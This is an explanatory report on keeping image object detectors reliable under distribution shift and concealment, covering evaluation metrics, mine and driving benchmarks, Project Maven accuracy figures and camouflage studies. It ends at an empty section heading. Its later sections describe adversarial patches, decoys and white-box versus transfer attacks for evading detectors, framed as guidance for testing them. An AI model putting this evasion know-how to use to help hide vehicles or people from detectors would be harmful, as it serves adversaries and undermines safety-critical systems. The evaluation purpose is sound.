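# Keeping image detectors reliable when conditions change and targets hide

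## How an image detector works and how it comes to fail

An image detector is a computer model that finds objects of chosen kinds in a picture, draws a box around each one and gives each box a score. Mine-clearance teams use detectors on drone photographs to find mines lying on the surface. Carmakers use them to find pedestrians and other vehicles, ecologists use them to sort pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, and armed forces use them to search aerial images for equipment. A classifier has the simpler job of giving a whole image one label, without locating anything in it.

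A fixed detector keeps the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) after deployment, even as the scenes in front of its camera change. Distribution shift is a difference between the images in a model's training set and the images it processes in use. Concealment is any change to a target or its surroundings meant to make the detector miss or mislabel the target. Either can cause a detector that did well in testing to miss half its targets.

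### From labelled images to boxes and scores

To train a detector, people first draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and record its class. The detector, a neural network, makes its own predictions on the same images, and the training program computes a loss, a number that grows with the errors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the loss for a detector called Fast R-CNN as the sum of two parts. One is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake raises the loss far more than a hesitant one. The other measures how far the predicted box is from the annotated box, and it counts only where there is an object. The program changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The network can therefore learn to rely on any regularity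 in the training images that lowers the loss, whether it is in the object or in the grass behind it.

For a new image, the trained network outputs a list of detections, each with a box (position, width and height), a class and a score between 0 and 1. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies them, while the original YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for every cell in one pass. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that many detectors calculate the score by multiplying the probability that the box holds any object by the probability of the class, so a box with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. The raw output can contain thousands of boxes per image, many of them near-copies, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring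 box in each cluster and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

The last step is the alert threshold. Boxes that score at or above it become alerts, and the system discards the rest. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms, so the operator has to choose the balance. A familiar value such as 0.5 is not a safe default. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) ran two public detectors on the same 4,306 test images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. At 0.25, they missed 4.3% and 2.3%. For some of the missed images, the detector had produced no box at all, which gave a score of 0.00, and no threshold can recover those images.

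### Recall, precision and average precision

To count errors, an evaluator must first decide when a predicted box matches a real object. The usual measure is box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and annotated boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left has an IoU of exactly 0.5, the most common threshold for a match.

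Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real targets. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) gives recall as TP/(TP+FN) and precision as TP/(TP+FP), where TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of missed targets and FP the number of false alerts.

Precision and recall both depend on the score threshold, so researchers usually report average precision (AP), which summarizes them over all thresholds. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) describes the computation. Researchers sort every predicted box in the test set by score, highest first, then compute precision and recall for the top box alone, for the top two, and so on to the end of the list. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes. The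 suffix "@0.5" means that a predicted box needs an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and "@0.50:0.95" means an average over ten minimum overlaps from 0.50 to 0.95, which is stricter.

AP is useful for comparing models but less suited to judging a deployed detector, which works at a single threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, object that AP does not show the miss rate at that threshold. AP can also understate how well a detector does its task. Sandireddy's two models had an mAP@0.5 of only about 0.75, yet they separated images with fire or smoke from the rest almost perfectly, because a slightly misplaced box still sets off the alarm.

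Many users need to decide whether a person should look at an image, and for that purpose it is easier to count images. Consider a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate (the share of target-free images that raise an alert). If 100 of 10,000 images contain a target, it raises 90 true alerts and, from the 9,900 empty images, 99 false ones. Precision is 90/189, or 48%. If conditions change so that recall falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate rises to 3%, the detector raises 50 true alerts and 297 false ones, and precision falls to 14%.

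| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 3% |
| True alerts | 90 | 50 |
| Missed targets | 10 | 50 |
| False alerts | 99 | 297 |
| Precision | 48% | 14% |

A reviewer used to open about two alerts to find each real target and now opens seven. The detector also misses five times as many targets. Even a 3% false-alarm rate produces many false alerts because empty images outnumber images with targets 99 to 1.

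### Three kinds of distribution shift

A detector may fail because scenes look different from those in its training images. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of DataEval, a software library for checking image data, gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. The correct label for a truck is the same in fog, but the training set contained few images like these. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the distribution of correct labels for a given image, P(Y|X), does not. Nightfall has a similar effect. Taylor and colleagues set a driving detector's threshold on clear daytime images so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, but at night the detector missed 28% to 36% with the same threshold. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within the limit, but with 43 to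 117 false alarms per image.

Targets may become more or less common even if each one looks the same as before. This is called label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a wildlife camera in a fixed spot may photograph deer daily in spring and hardly ever in autumn. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) followed 546 such cameras and found pronounced changes over time in both the mix of species and the background. A change in frequency alone can change precision substantially. With the original 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, the same detector's precision rises from 48% to 91% if 1,000 of the 10,000 images contain a target, and drops to about 8% if only 10 do.

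What counts as a target may also change, which is usually called concept shift. DataEval gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles a known class but belongs in a different one. P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an image, changes, so the learned answer is wrong for images that look ordinary. Concept shift is the hardest of the three kinds of shift to notice. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data rather than images, changed the labels but not the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets a monitor without access to labels responded almost exactly as it did when nothing had changed.

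Conditions often change in several ways at once. Snow, for example, whitens the ground and also drives some animals elsewhere. *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey by Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), points out that detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers. A detector may still recognise a car but place the box badly because cars in a new city appear at a different size. If its early stages propose no region around an object, improving the later stages cannot recover that object.

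### Why a high test score may not carry over

Developers normally keep some of their labelled images out of training and test the model on them. This held-out test can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training pictures, but not that it relies on something peculiar to their source, because the held-out pictures share the peculiarity. A fixed camera, for example, photographs the same background thousands of times. If boar turn up mainly at the camera facing a leaning birch, the model learns to treat the birch as a sign of boar, and it still scores well on held-out images from that camera. Such models, in the words of *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), "learn the cameras as much as the animals". *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) recounts the finding of Beery, Van Horn and Perona that tests of this kind substantially overstate accuracy at new locations.

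A detector can lose most of its accuracy on images from a collection it was not trained on. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of detector separately on four image collections and tested each version on all four. The version trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, reached an mAP of 0.402 on Cityscapes, but only 0.025 on BDD100K, also a driving collection, and 0.015 on the everyday photographs of COCO. (These figures follow the column headings of the results table; the paper's running text swaps the training and test collections.) Different class names explain little of this drop, since the test scored only classes that both collections shared. The version trained on BDD100K, which includes night, rain and snow, scored lower on its own collection, at 0.298, but still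 reached 0.275 on Cityscapes, so choosing between the two by their scores on their own collections would favour the one that transferred worse.

Some systems lose much less. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a wildlife system whose classifier scored 0.991 on held-out animal crops, on a scale that combines precision and recall, and whose full pipeline scored 0.902 on images from new sources. Part of that drop comes from comparing the classifier alone with the full pipeline, which scored only 0.916 on the held-out images. A score on familiar images does not show whether the loss elsewhere will be slight or severe. Measuring that loss requires images from elsewhere, which is why *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines, separately tests performance beyond the training environment.

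The detector's own confidence scores are also an unreliable warning. The same parameters that produce a wrong answer also produce its score, and training raises scores on familiar patterns without teaching the network to lower them on strange ones. A pale round stone in a new country may match the learned outline of a mine and score 0.95. Shin and Kim (2026) observe in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that many deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically, so these errors go unnoticed. In an industrial inspection test in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026), a filter that flagged predictions below 0.95 confidence caught 2 of 19 errors. Missed objects are worse because they have no confidence score, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. A reviewer who checks only doubtful detections may never see them.

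### How concealment differs from accidental shift

An image detector can fail because of conditions unrelated to it, such as fog and snow, or because someone who gains from the error conceals a target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its classification of attacks on machine learning, which covers deliberate interference that makes a system's predictions serve an adversary's objective but excludes ordinary inaccuracy. The idea goes back at least to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). Most methods of the time assumed that the data arose independently of the classifier, but in spam, fraud and surveillance, adversaries were altering the data to produce misses.

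An adversary who chooses the change can look for whatever the detector handles badly and present more of it, so the errors are not spread at random. The adversary might use a crafted pattern (a printed or painted pattern computed to lower a detector's score) or a decoy that draws alerts away from the real target. A weakness that barely lowers average accuracy may therefore decide whether the adversary succeeds.

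Concealment may also leave the background unchanged. Hiding every target in the 10,000 images alters only 100 of them, or 1%, so a check on the general look of the incoming images could easily miss the change. Suppose that recall falls to 50% while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The detector then raises 50 true and 99 false alerts, a total of 149 instead of 189, and the operator may assume that fewer targets appeared.

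Finally, opponents can change their disguise each time the detector is corrected. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats attacks as a case in which the data arriving after deployment depend on the deployed model. Retraining a detector on one disguise gives opponents a reason to find another, and *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) concludes that the defender is always one step behind. That may be too pessimistic for physical targets. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) draws its examples of the arms race from spam filtering and malware, where new variants are easy to produce. Repainting a vehicle takes time and materials, and its owner may never learn whether the paint worked. The same paper argues that designers who anticipate attacks can slow the race by making each step take more effort.

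To keep a detector reliable, developers can test it before deployment in new places, seasons and weather and against targets that hide, and train it to handle a wider range of both conditions and hiding. After deployment, operators can use unlabelled images to watch for a decline in performance, have human reviewers correct the output, retrain the detector at intervals, and check each new version before it replaces the old one. Some systems also update the model from unlabelled images as they arrive. When targets respond to every update, the value of any of these measures depends on how long its benefit lasts.

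## Testing a detector in new places, seasons and weather

An out-of-distribution test measures how well a detector works on images from places, times or conditions absent from its training data. Developers can run one before deployment, and they need only labelled images of this kind. The two problems most likely to spoil the test are wrong labels and test images that resemble the training images too closely.

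### Withholding whole places and days

A random fifth of the labelled images makes a poor test set when the images come from video. If a robot films a mine for 40 consecutive frames and the developer splits them at random, a test frame has both of its neighbours in the test set only about 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training set, so a detector can score well by memorising the scene.

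To test a detector under new conditions, developers should keep whole groups of images on one side of the split between training and test data. They can withhold entire sites to test for new places, a block of months to test for new seasons, and every image from one camera to test for new sensors. A detector that will be used at a new site in winter with a new camera needs a test in which all three differ from training. Tests in which only one differs are also useful because they can show which change reduces accuracy.

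The developer then sets the score threshold on familiar images, since an operator will have no labelled images from a new site, and runs the detector on both the familiar and the withheld test sets. The developer should report recall separately for each condition and class, along with the number of targets in each. If a detector finds 90% of 900 daytime targets and 40% of 100 night-time ones, its overall recall is 85%, which hides the failure at night. False alarms are best reported per image or per square kilometre, because precision changes with how common targets are, even when the detector is unchanged.

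In an early study, Baur and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on drone images to find the PFM-1, a small plastic "butterfly" mine. *SULAND v2* reports that accuracy was 99.3% on a test set only partly withheld from training, but 71.5% on one withheld completely. The study used only 183 image crops, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Detection also got worse when soil partly buried the mines or vegetation covered them.

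### Checking the labels before blaming the model

The most complete public test of this kind for mines uses SULAND, an image collection that Vivoli and colleagues released in 2024. A ground robot filmed harmless stand-ins for two mines, the PFM-1 and the star-shaped PMA-2. The training scenes were filmed in Italy, on grass and gravel in sun, cloud and shade. A separate set from the United States differs in vegetation, slope, camera angle, distance, and the colour and size of the targets. The collection has 33,771 images: 22,756 for training, 2,836 for validation (choosing settings), 3,743 for testing on familiar scenes and 4,436 from the United States.

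For *SULAND v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues checked the collection's labels frame by frame before testing any new detectors. They found mines without boxes, boxes that remained after the mine had left the frame, and boxes drawn too loosely. In the American images, the codes for the two mine types were also swapped. The team redrew the labels by hand, and three reviewers voted on each correction. The old labels for the Italian images had only 62% precision and 51% recall when scored against the corrected ones.

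To measure how much these label errors affected the results, the team scored the same predictions against both the old and the corrected labels. Five sizes of YOLOv8, trained on the corrected labels, averaged 87.5% mAP@50 on the Italian test set when scored against the corrected labels and 43.0% against the old ones.

The swapped codes were even more misleading on the American images. YOLOv8 models trained on the old labels averaged only 10.1% there, and swapping the codes back, with no other change, raised the average to 35.0%. For models trained on the corrected labels, the same step raised the average from 10.5% to 38.2%, and the remaining label corrections brought it to 42.9%. The clerical error accounted for more than 25 points of these models' apparent failure, but the gap between 87.5% and 42.9% is still large.

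An evaluator can quickly catch a swap like this by scoring the boxes once with their classes and once without. If the score is much higher without them, the detector is finding the objects, but either its class names or the labels are wrong. Looking at a sample of the supposed misses and false alarms usually shows which.

### What 35 detectors did on unfamiliar ground

With the labels corrected, the team trained 35 detector configurations from nine families on the Italian scenes and tested them in both countries. All 35 scored lower on the American scenes, but by very different amounts.

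| Detector | mAP@50, Italy | mAP@50, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.397 |
| YOLO11-Large | 0.906 | 0.529 | 0.843 | 0.430 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.805 | 0.675 |
| YOLO26-Nano | 0.874 | 0.235 | 0.785 | 0.194 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.851 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 0.599 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 0.788 | 0.187 | 0.702 | 0.184 |
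| D-FINE-Large | 0.777 | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.537 |

YOLOv12-Small was the best detector in Italy but found only 40% of the targets in the United States. RF-DETR-Large scored 0.028 lower than YOLOv12-Small in Italy and 0.329 higher in the United States. However, RF-DETR-Large was slower, processing 22 images per second on the test hardware compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small.

Even the best detector missed about a third of the labelled targets. The published recall counts boxes in single frames, but a robot that films a mine for several seconds has many chances to find it. Recall per mine could be much higher, or barely higher if the misses are concentrated on a few difficult mines. The researchers also chose each detection threshold to balance precision and recall on Italian validation images. A mine-clearance team would probably set the threshold lower and accept more false alarms.

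Precision held up better than recall in many of the models. D-FINE-XLarge had 98% precision on the American scenes but found only 36% of the targets. Almost all the alerts an operator saw would be correct, but the operator would have no sign that the detector had missed most of the mines. Precision was high partly because 81% of the American images contain a target, compared with 27% of the Italian test images. In a real survey, nearly all the frames would be empty, so precision would be lower.

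The ranking calls for some caution because the 4,436 American images come from ten folders of video, so they amount to far fewer than 4,436 independent trials, and the team trained each model only once, with one random seed. Picking the best of 35 models on a test set also slightly overstates the winner's performance, so RF-DETR-Large should be tested at a third location before anyone relies on the figure of 0.799. Place, vegetation, viewpoint and target appearance changed together, so the benchmark cannot separate their effects. By contrast, AMLID, a 2025 collection by Gallagher and Oughton, contains images of 21 types of inert mine in two seasons, at four altitudes and in three kinds of light, but has no separate test in a new region.

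### Fog, rain, snow and night on the road

Driving researchers have more images and can report each condition separately. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them without adjustment on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another driving collection, ACDC. All five did worst at night, when mAP@50 fell by 50% to 63% from its clear-weather value. Rain reduced it by 19% to 35% and snow by 16% to 24%, while fog made almost no difference.

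The results for YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, show why recall should accompany the average.

| Condition | mAP@50, four classes | Recall, cars | Recall, people | People in test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.682 | 76% | 55% | 4,242 |
| Fog | 0.688 | 76% | 45% | 238 |
| Rain | 0.517 | 74% | 42% | 1,826 |
| Snow | 0.516 | 77% | 47% | 778 |
| Night | 0.317 | 60% | 36% | 829 |

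The detector found 55% of the people in clear weather but only 45% in fog. The average score across classes did not fall, because the scores for trucks and buses rose, but the fog images contain only 23 buses, too few for a reliable score. The night images also contain too few trucks. Each of the three YOLO detectors found five of the 22, a recall of 23%, but with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 10% and 43%.

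The ranking of detectors can also depend on which summary figure is used. Faster R-CNN kept 80% of its clear-weather score across the four conditions, the highest share of the five detectors, while YOLO11m kept 75%. But YOLO11m was more accurate in bad conditions, averaging 0.509 against 0.450, because it started from a higher score. The share retained is useful for studying robustness, but someone choosing a detector for use in rain needs to compare the scores measured in those conditions.

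Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to weather and light alone, but their design cannot establish this. The training and test images come from different collections, with different streets and cameras, and the team ran no clear-weather test on ACDC to measure how much of the loss those differences cause. The detectors lost almost nothing in fog, which suggests that the different streets and cameras cannot account for most of the loss. The large drop at night also fits Taylor and colleagues' finding that a threshold set in daylight let through far more misses after dark. The result for DETR, the weakest of the five detectors, is harder to interpret because DETR may have been poorly trained. It scored only 0.28 in clear weather, and the team gave every detector the same learning rate.

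The same study checked whether confidence scores remained accurate by comparing the average confidence of the predicted boxes with the share that were correct. For the YOLO detectors, the two differed by less than three percentage points on average in every condition, including night. This is reassuring about the boxes the detectors drew, but the comparison excludes missed pedestrians, so the gap stayed small even as recall fell.

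### Project Maven's figures

The most widely quoted military figures are for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. They come from older models and are useful mainly as history. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, describes these as test results for objects in general and says the training data was skewed towards deserts. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, gives the same two Bloomberg figures as rates for identifying tanks and says Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow.

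A second set of figures comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the book *Project Maven* (2026). The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), gives a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In The Wire China's interview *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), Manson put the Philippine figure at 30% or lower. Scores in Ukraine were between 10% and 30% until contractors retrained the models on local images. The models had trouble with snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) also discusses the period before anyone had adapted the models to Ukraine.

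These public accounts omit nearly everything an evaluator would need, including the number of images, the sensor, the score threshold and the rule for counting a detection as correct. It is unclear whether "60%" is recall or precision, and if it is precision, the number of missed targets is unknown. The accounts also do not establish that the analysts and the software examined the same images, or that the Afghan and Philippine figures describe the same model and the same kinds of object.

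Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. A Lawfare reviewer says officials may sometimes have given Manson a curated view of the project. There is even less evidence for the broader claim that Maven made strikes more precise. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that it made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

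The direction of the Maven figures is believable because it matches what researchers have measured openly on mines and roads, but their exact size deserves little weight. The easiest figure to use is a less famous one from the Economist's review, which reported that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a commander searching 100 square kilometres could expect about 1,000 false detections for people to check.

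### Whether a familiar score predicts an unfamiliar one

Systematic tests on real shifts are fairly recent. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a group of datasets in which some times, regions or sources of data are held back for testing. In 2023 Mao and colleagues released COCO-O, which tests detectors on natural changes in appearance and context rather than artificial blur or noise. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared many classifiers and found that accuracy on familiar images usually correlated closely with accuracy on shifted ones, with some exceptions. If that held for detectors, a developer could pick the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to remain the best in new conditions.

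In *SULAND v2*, mine detectors' scores on Italian images only weakly predict their scores on American images. The correlation between the two mAP@50 scores is only about 0.2 across all 35 configurations, but about 0.6 among the 24 YOLO-type models. An ordinary test score may therefore be a rough guide for choosing between similar models, but it is very little help in choosing a model family.

### Larger models or more varied data

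Making a detector larger is an unreliable way to prepare it for new conditions. In the mine benchmark, the largest version scored best on the American scenes in only four of the nine detector families. YOLO11's score fell from 0.529 to 0.438 when it grew from 25 million to 57 million parameters, and D-FINE's fell from 0.569 to 0.449 between its two largest sizes. In the road tests, replacing the smallest YOLOv8 with the medium version raised the average bad-weather score from 0.437 to 0.501. The medium version kept 75% of its clear-weather score in bad weather, compared with 73% for the smallest, so most of the gain came from better detection in general.

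RF-DETR is the important exception, as its score on the American scenes rose from 0.600 to 0.799 when its size increased from 32 million to 135 million parameters. Unlike the others, it uses DINOv2 as its backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. DINOv2 learned from a large collection of unlabelled images before the mine training began. This kind of broad pretraining is the most promising change in newer detectors, and it may explain why the extra size helped.

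The benchmark cannot confirm this explanation, because RF-DETR also differs from the other families in design and image resolution. Two other results suggest that broad pretraining alone does not explain the scores. YOLO-Worldv2 also had broad pretraining, on a large detection dataset and captioned images, but scored between 0.417 and 0.513, about the same as ordinary YOLO models. Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design with conventional pretraining, beat every detector except RF-DETR-Large. Newer models did not always score higher either, as the nano version of YOLO26 scored lower than the nano version of the older YOLOv8.

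The evidence for varied data is more direct, because Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the training collection. On BDD100K, the version trained on Cityscapes scored 0.025, while the versions trained on everyday photographs scored 0.131 (COCO) and 0.103 (Objects365). (These figures again follow the column headings of the results table.) Variety helped more than a matching subject, since Cityscapes and BDD100K both show street scenes. On Cityscapes images, the Objects365 version scored 0.268, close to the BDD100K version's 0.275.

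When the researchers also accepted class names with similar meanings, such as one collection's word for a vehicle in place of another's, no score rose by more than 0.036. The Cityscapes version still reached only 0.030 on COCO. Collection size is a more serious complication, because Cityscapes is by far the smallest of the four, and some of the broader collections' advantage may come from having more images rather than more varied ones.

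None of these studies varied both model size and training data on the same shifted test, so the two can only be compared indirectly. The results still favour collecting more varied data before enlarging the model. Larger models sometimes did better and sometimes worse, while models trained on narrow data did poorly on every outside collection in the grid. A team preparing a mine detector for a new country would do better to photograph targets at several more sites than to double the size of its model. It should then use one site kept out of training to choose between models, and another to test the chosen one.

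## Testing a detector against targets that hide

Tests in new places and weather measure how well a detector works when nobody is trying to mislead it. When targets hide, the tester must also choose the kind of concealment and how much freedom to give the hider, and both choices strongly affect the result.

### Four kinds of concealment

Blending and partial cover reduce the evidence of a target in the image, so the detector usually gives it a low score or draws no box. Netting, branches or ground-coloured paint weaken the outline and texture that the detector responds to, and soil over a mine hides part of it. If too little of the target is visible, no training can enable the detector to find it.

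A target with an unfamiliar appearance is in plain view but doesn't look like the training images. A person can usually still recognise it at once. Discussing stripes on Russian trucks, Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a pattern missing from a detector's training images would affect its performance.

A hider computes a crafted pattern to lower a particular model's average score over many views of the target, so that the effect does not depend on one camera position. The pattern can work while covering only part of the target. Because it depends on that model's parameters, it may have no effect on another model.

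A decoy adds a false target without changing the real one, so a detector may find every real target and still become much less useful. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the detector raised 90 true alerts and 99 false ones. If an opponent adds 200 images of decoys and the detector flags 90% of them, it raises 180 more false alerts. Recall stays at 90%, but precision falls from 48% to 24%.

A tester can separate the first three effects by photographing the same target bare, under a plain grey cover, under an arbitrary print of the same size, and under the crafted pattern. The drop in detection from bare to grey comes from covering part of the target. Any further drop under the arbitrary print comes from its unfamiliar look, and only the additional drop under the crafted pattern comes from the computation used to design it.

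### What to fix before the test

The tester must first state what the hider knows. In a white-box attack, the hider has the detector's parameters and uses them to compute a pattern meant to fool it. In a black-box transfer attack, the hider lacks that access, so they have to compute the pattern on another model and hope it also works on the detector. Full knowledge makes the test harsher, and it is reasonable to assume when anyone can download the detector's parameters. If the detector has a defence, the tester must also say whether the hider knows about it.

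The next step is to limit how much of the target the hider may change. Without a limit, the hider can cover the target completely, and the test measures nothing about the detector. The limit should also be realistic for the target. For example, a soldier can wear a printed shirt, but a printed hood would block the soldier's view.

Distance, angle and light need the same care. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says the result depends on factors including the target's pose and clothing, the scene, the lighting, and the pattern's location, scale and orientation. It criticises earlier physical tests as unsystematic. Its own test used life-size cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled light and showed the patterns on a screen.

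*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) measured how much distance and angle affect whether an attack succeeds. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patterns to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each scene. An attack succeeded if a classifier gave the object the false label the pattern was designed to produce. They compared the results from these photographs with those from a common shortcut, in which the tester digitally pastes the pattern onto an image and tilts or shrinks it to suit the view.

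| Distance | Angle | Success in real photographs | Success predicted by pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% |
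| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% |

The two overall averages differ by only six points, but the shortcut predicted 60% success at close range and a steep angle, where the real pattern almost never worked. Beyond three metres, it underestimated the success rate. The real rate also went back up to 67% at steep angles between one and three metres, so testers cannot assume that success falls steadily as the angle grows. They have to report results for each combination of distance and angle. These figures are for a classifier, and a detector's could differ.

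Finally, the tester has to define failure. Labelling a tank as a truck is an error for someone counting tanks but may be harmless to someone looking for any vehicle. A box that covers only a third of a mine counts as a miss under the usual overlap rule, although it would still lead a deminer to the right spot. Some failures would happen without concealment, so Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without the pattern from the rate with it and call the difference the attack gain. If a detector misses 25% of bare signs and 40% of patterned ones at a given distance, the attack gain is 15 percentage points.

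### Camouflage and partial cover

Most research on detecting objects that blend into their background, called camouflaged object detection, uses photographs of animals, such as moths on bark and seahorses among coral. The best-known dataset is COD10K. Models for this task usually mark the object's exact pixels instead of drawing a box around it. Researchers often score them with the structure measure, which compares the predicted shape with the true one and equals 1 for a perfect match.

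Scores on this measure are now high. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reached 0.934 on COD10K in *Look Where Camouflage Breaks*, compared with 0.776 for SINet, a model from 2020. Their system first processes the whole image at low resolution and measures how closely each suspected region resembles its surroundings at several scales. It then selects up to three areas to examine in more detail and changes its first answer only where the closer view seems to help.

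The closer views helped most with small targets. When each hidden object filled less than 5% of the picture, they raised a combined measure of pixel precision and recall from 0.705 to 0.817. The score for objects filling 5% to 25% was 0.924. A mine in a drone photograph fills far less than 5%, so a mine-clearance team that relied on an average over all sizes would overestimate the detector.

Detectors have improved less at finding every hidden object in an image than at outlining the objects. On 330 images with at least two hidden objects each, the new system found 74.8% of the objects, and ZoomNeXt, a model from 2024, found 74.7%.

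Ordinary detectors do much worse on these animals. In *YCDa*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four fast detectors on a version of COD10K with boxes and 68 classes. The detectors scored between 8.5 and 18.4 mAP out of 100. When the team changed the first layer to process brightness separately from colour, which is often misleading in camouflage, the scores rose to between 14.7 and 19.6. Part of the difficulty is naming the animal, since a detector that boxes a moth but calls it something else gets no credit. Broader training may help. YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text, had already learned from large general collections. In *SDDF* (2026), three sizes of it scored between 38.5 and 45.7 after further training on camouflaged objects. That test used a different collection, so the scores are not directly comparable with those in *YCDa*.

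A high score on COD10K also doesn't show that a detector avoids false alarms, because nearly all the standard test images contain a hidden object. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, added 1,000 images of empty scenery and 2,000 of objects in plain view. Two leading models reported a camouflaged object in about 95% of the empty scenes and in every image of a plainly visible object. Retraining the models with such images reduced their false-alarm rates on empty scenes to about 8%.

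The team's own model did best, recognising 93% of the images with a camouflaged object and raising false alarms on 5% of the empty ones. With 100 targets in 10,000 images, as in the earlier example, it would raise 93 true alerts and 495 false ones, a precision of 16%. Precision could be lower in real surveys, because the researchers split the empty scenes at random between training and testing.

Poor images can make hidden objects harder to find. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) measured the overlap between the object pixels predicted by the model SINet-v2 and the true ones. The model scored 0.734 on clean COD10K images, 0.730 with artificial fog, 0.566 with digital noise and 0.549 with artificial motion blur. A moving drone can easily produce motion blur, so testing camouflage only with sharp photographs leaves out a likely cause of failure. Sayem did not blur images of unconcealed objects for comparison,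 so it is unknown how much camouflage adds to the harm from blur.

The best recent evidence on military vehicles comes from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO. The researchers trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 mAP on other uncamouflaged vehicles, but 56.8 on 303 photographs of real vehicles under camouflage. It scored 54.1 on vehicles under foliage, 60.4 under netting and 75.4 under multi-spectral covers, which are meant to work against other sensors as well as ordinary cameras.

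Most of these vehicles remained clearly visible, because the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart once branches or nets hid their distinguishing details. The 30-point drop is therefore a poor guide to how many vehicles a drone would miss from above. The photographs with and without camouflage also show different vehicles in different places, which may account for some of the drop. The multi-spectral images cover only four of the seven vehicle types tested.

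### Crafted patterns in the October 2026 evaluation

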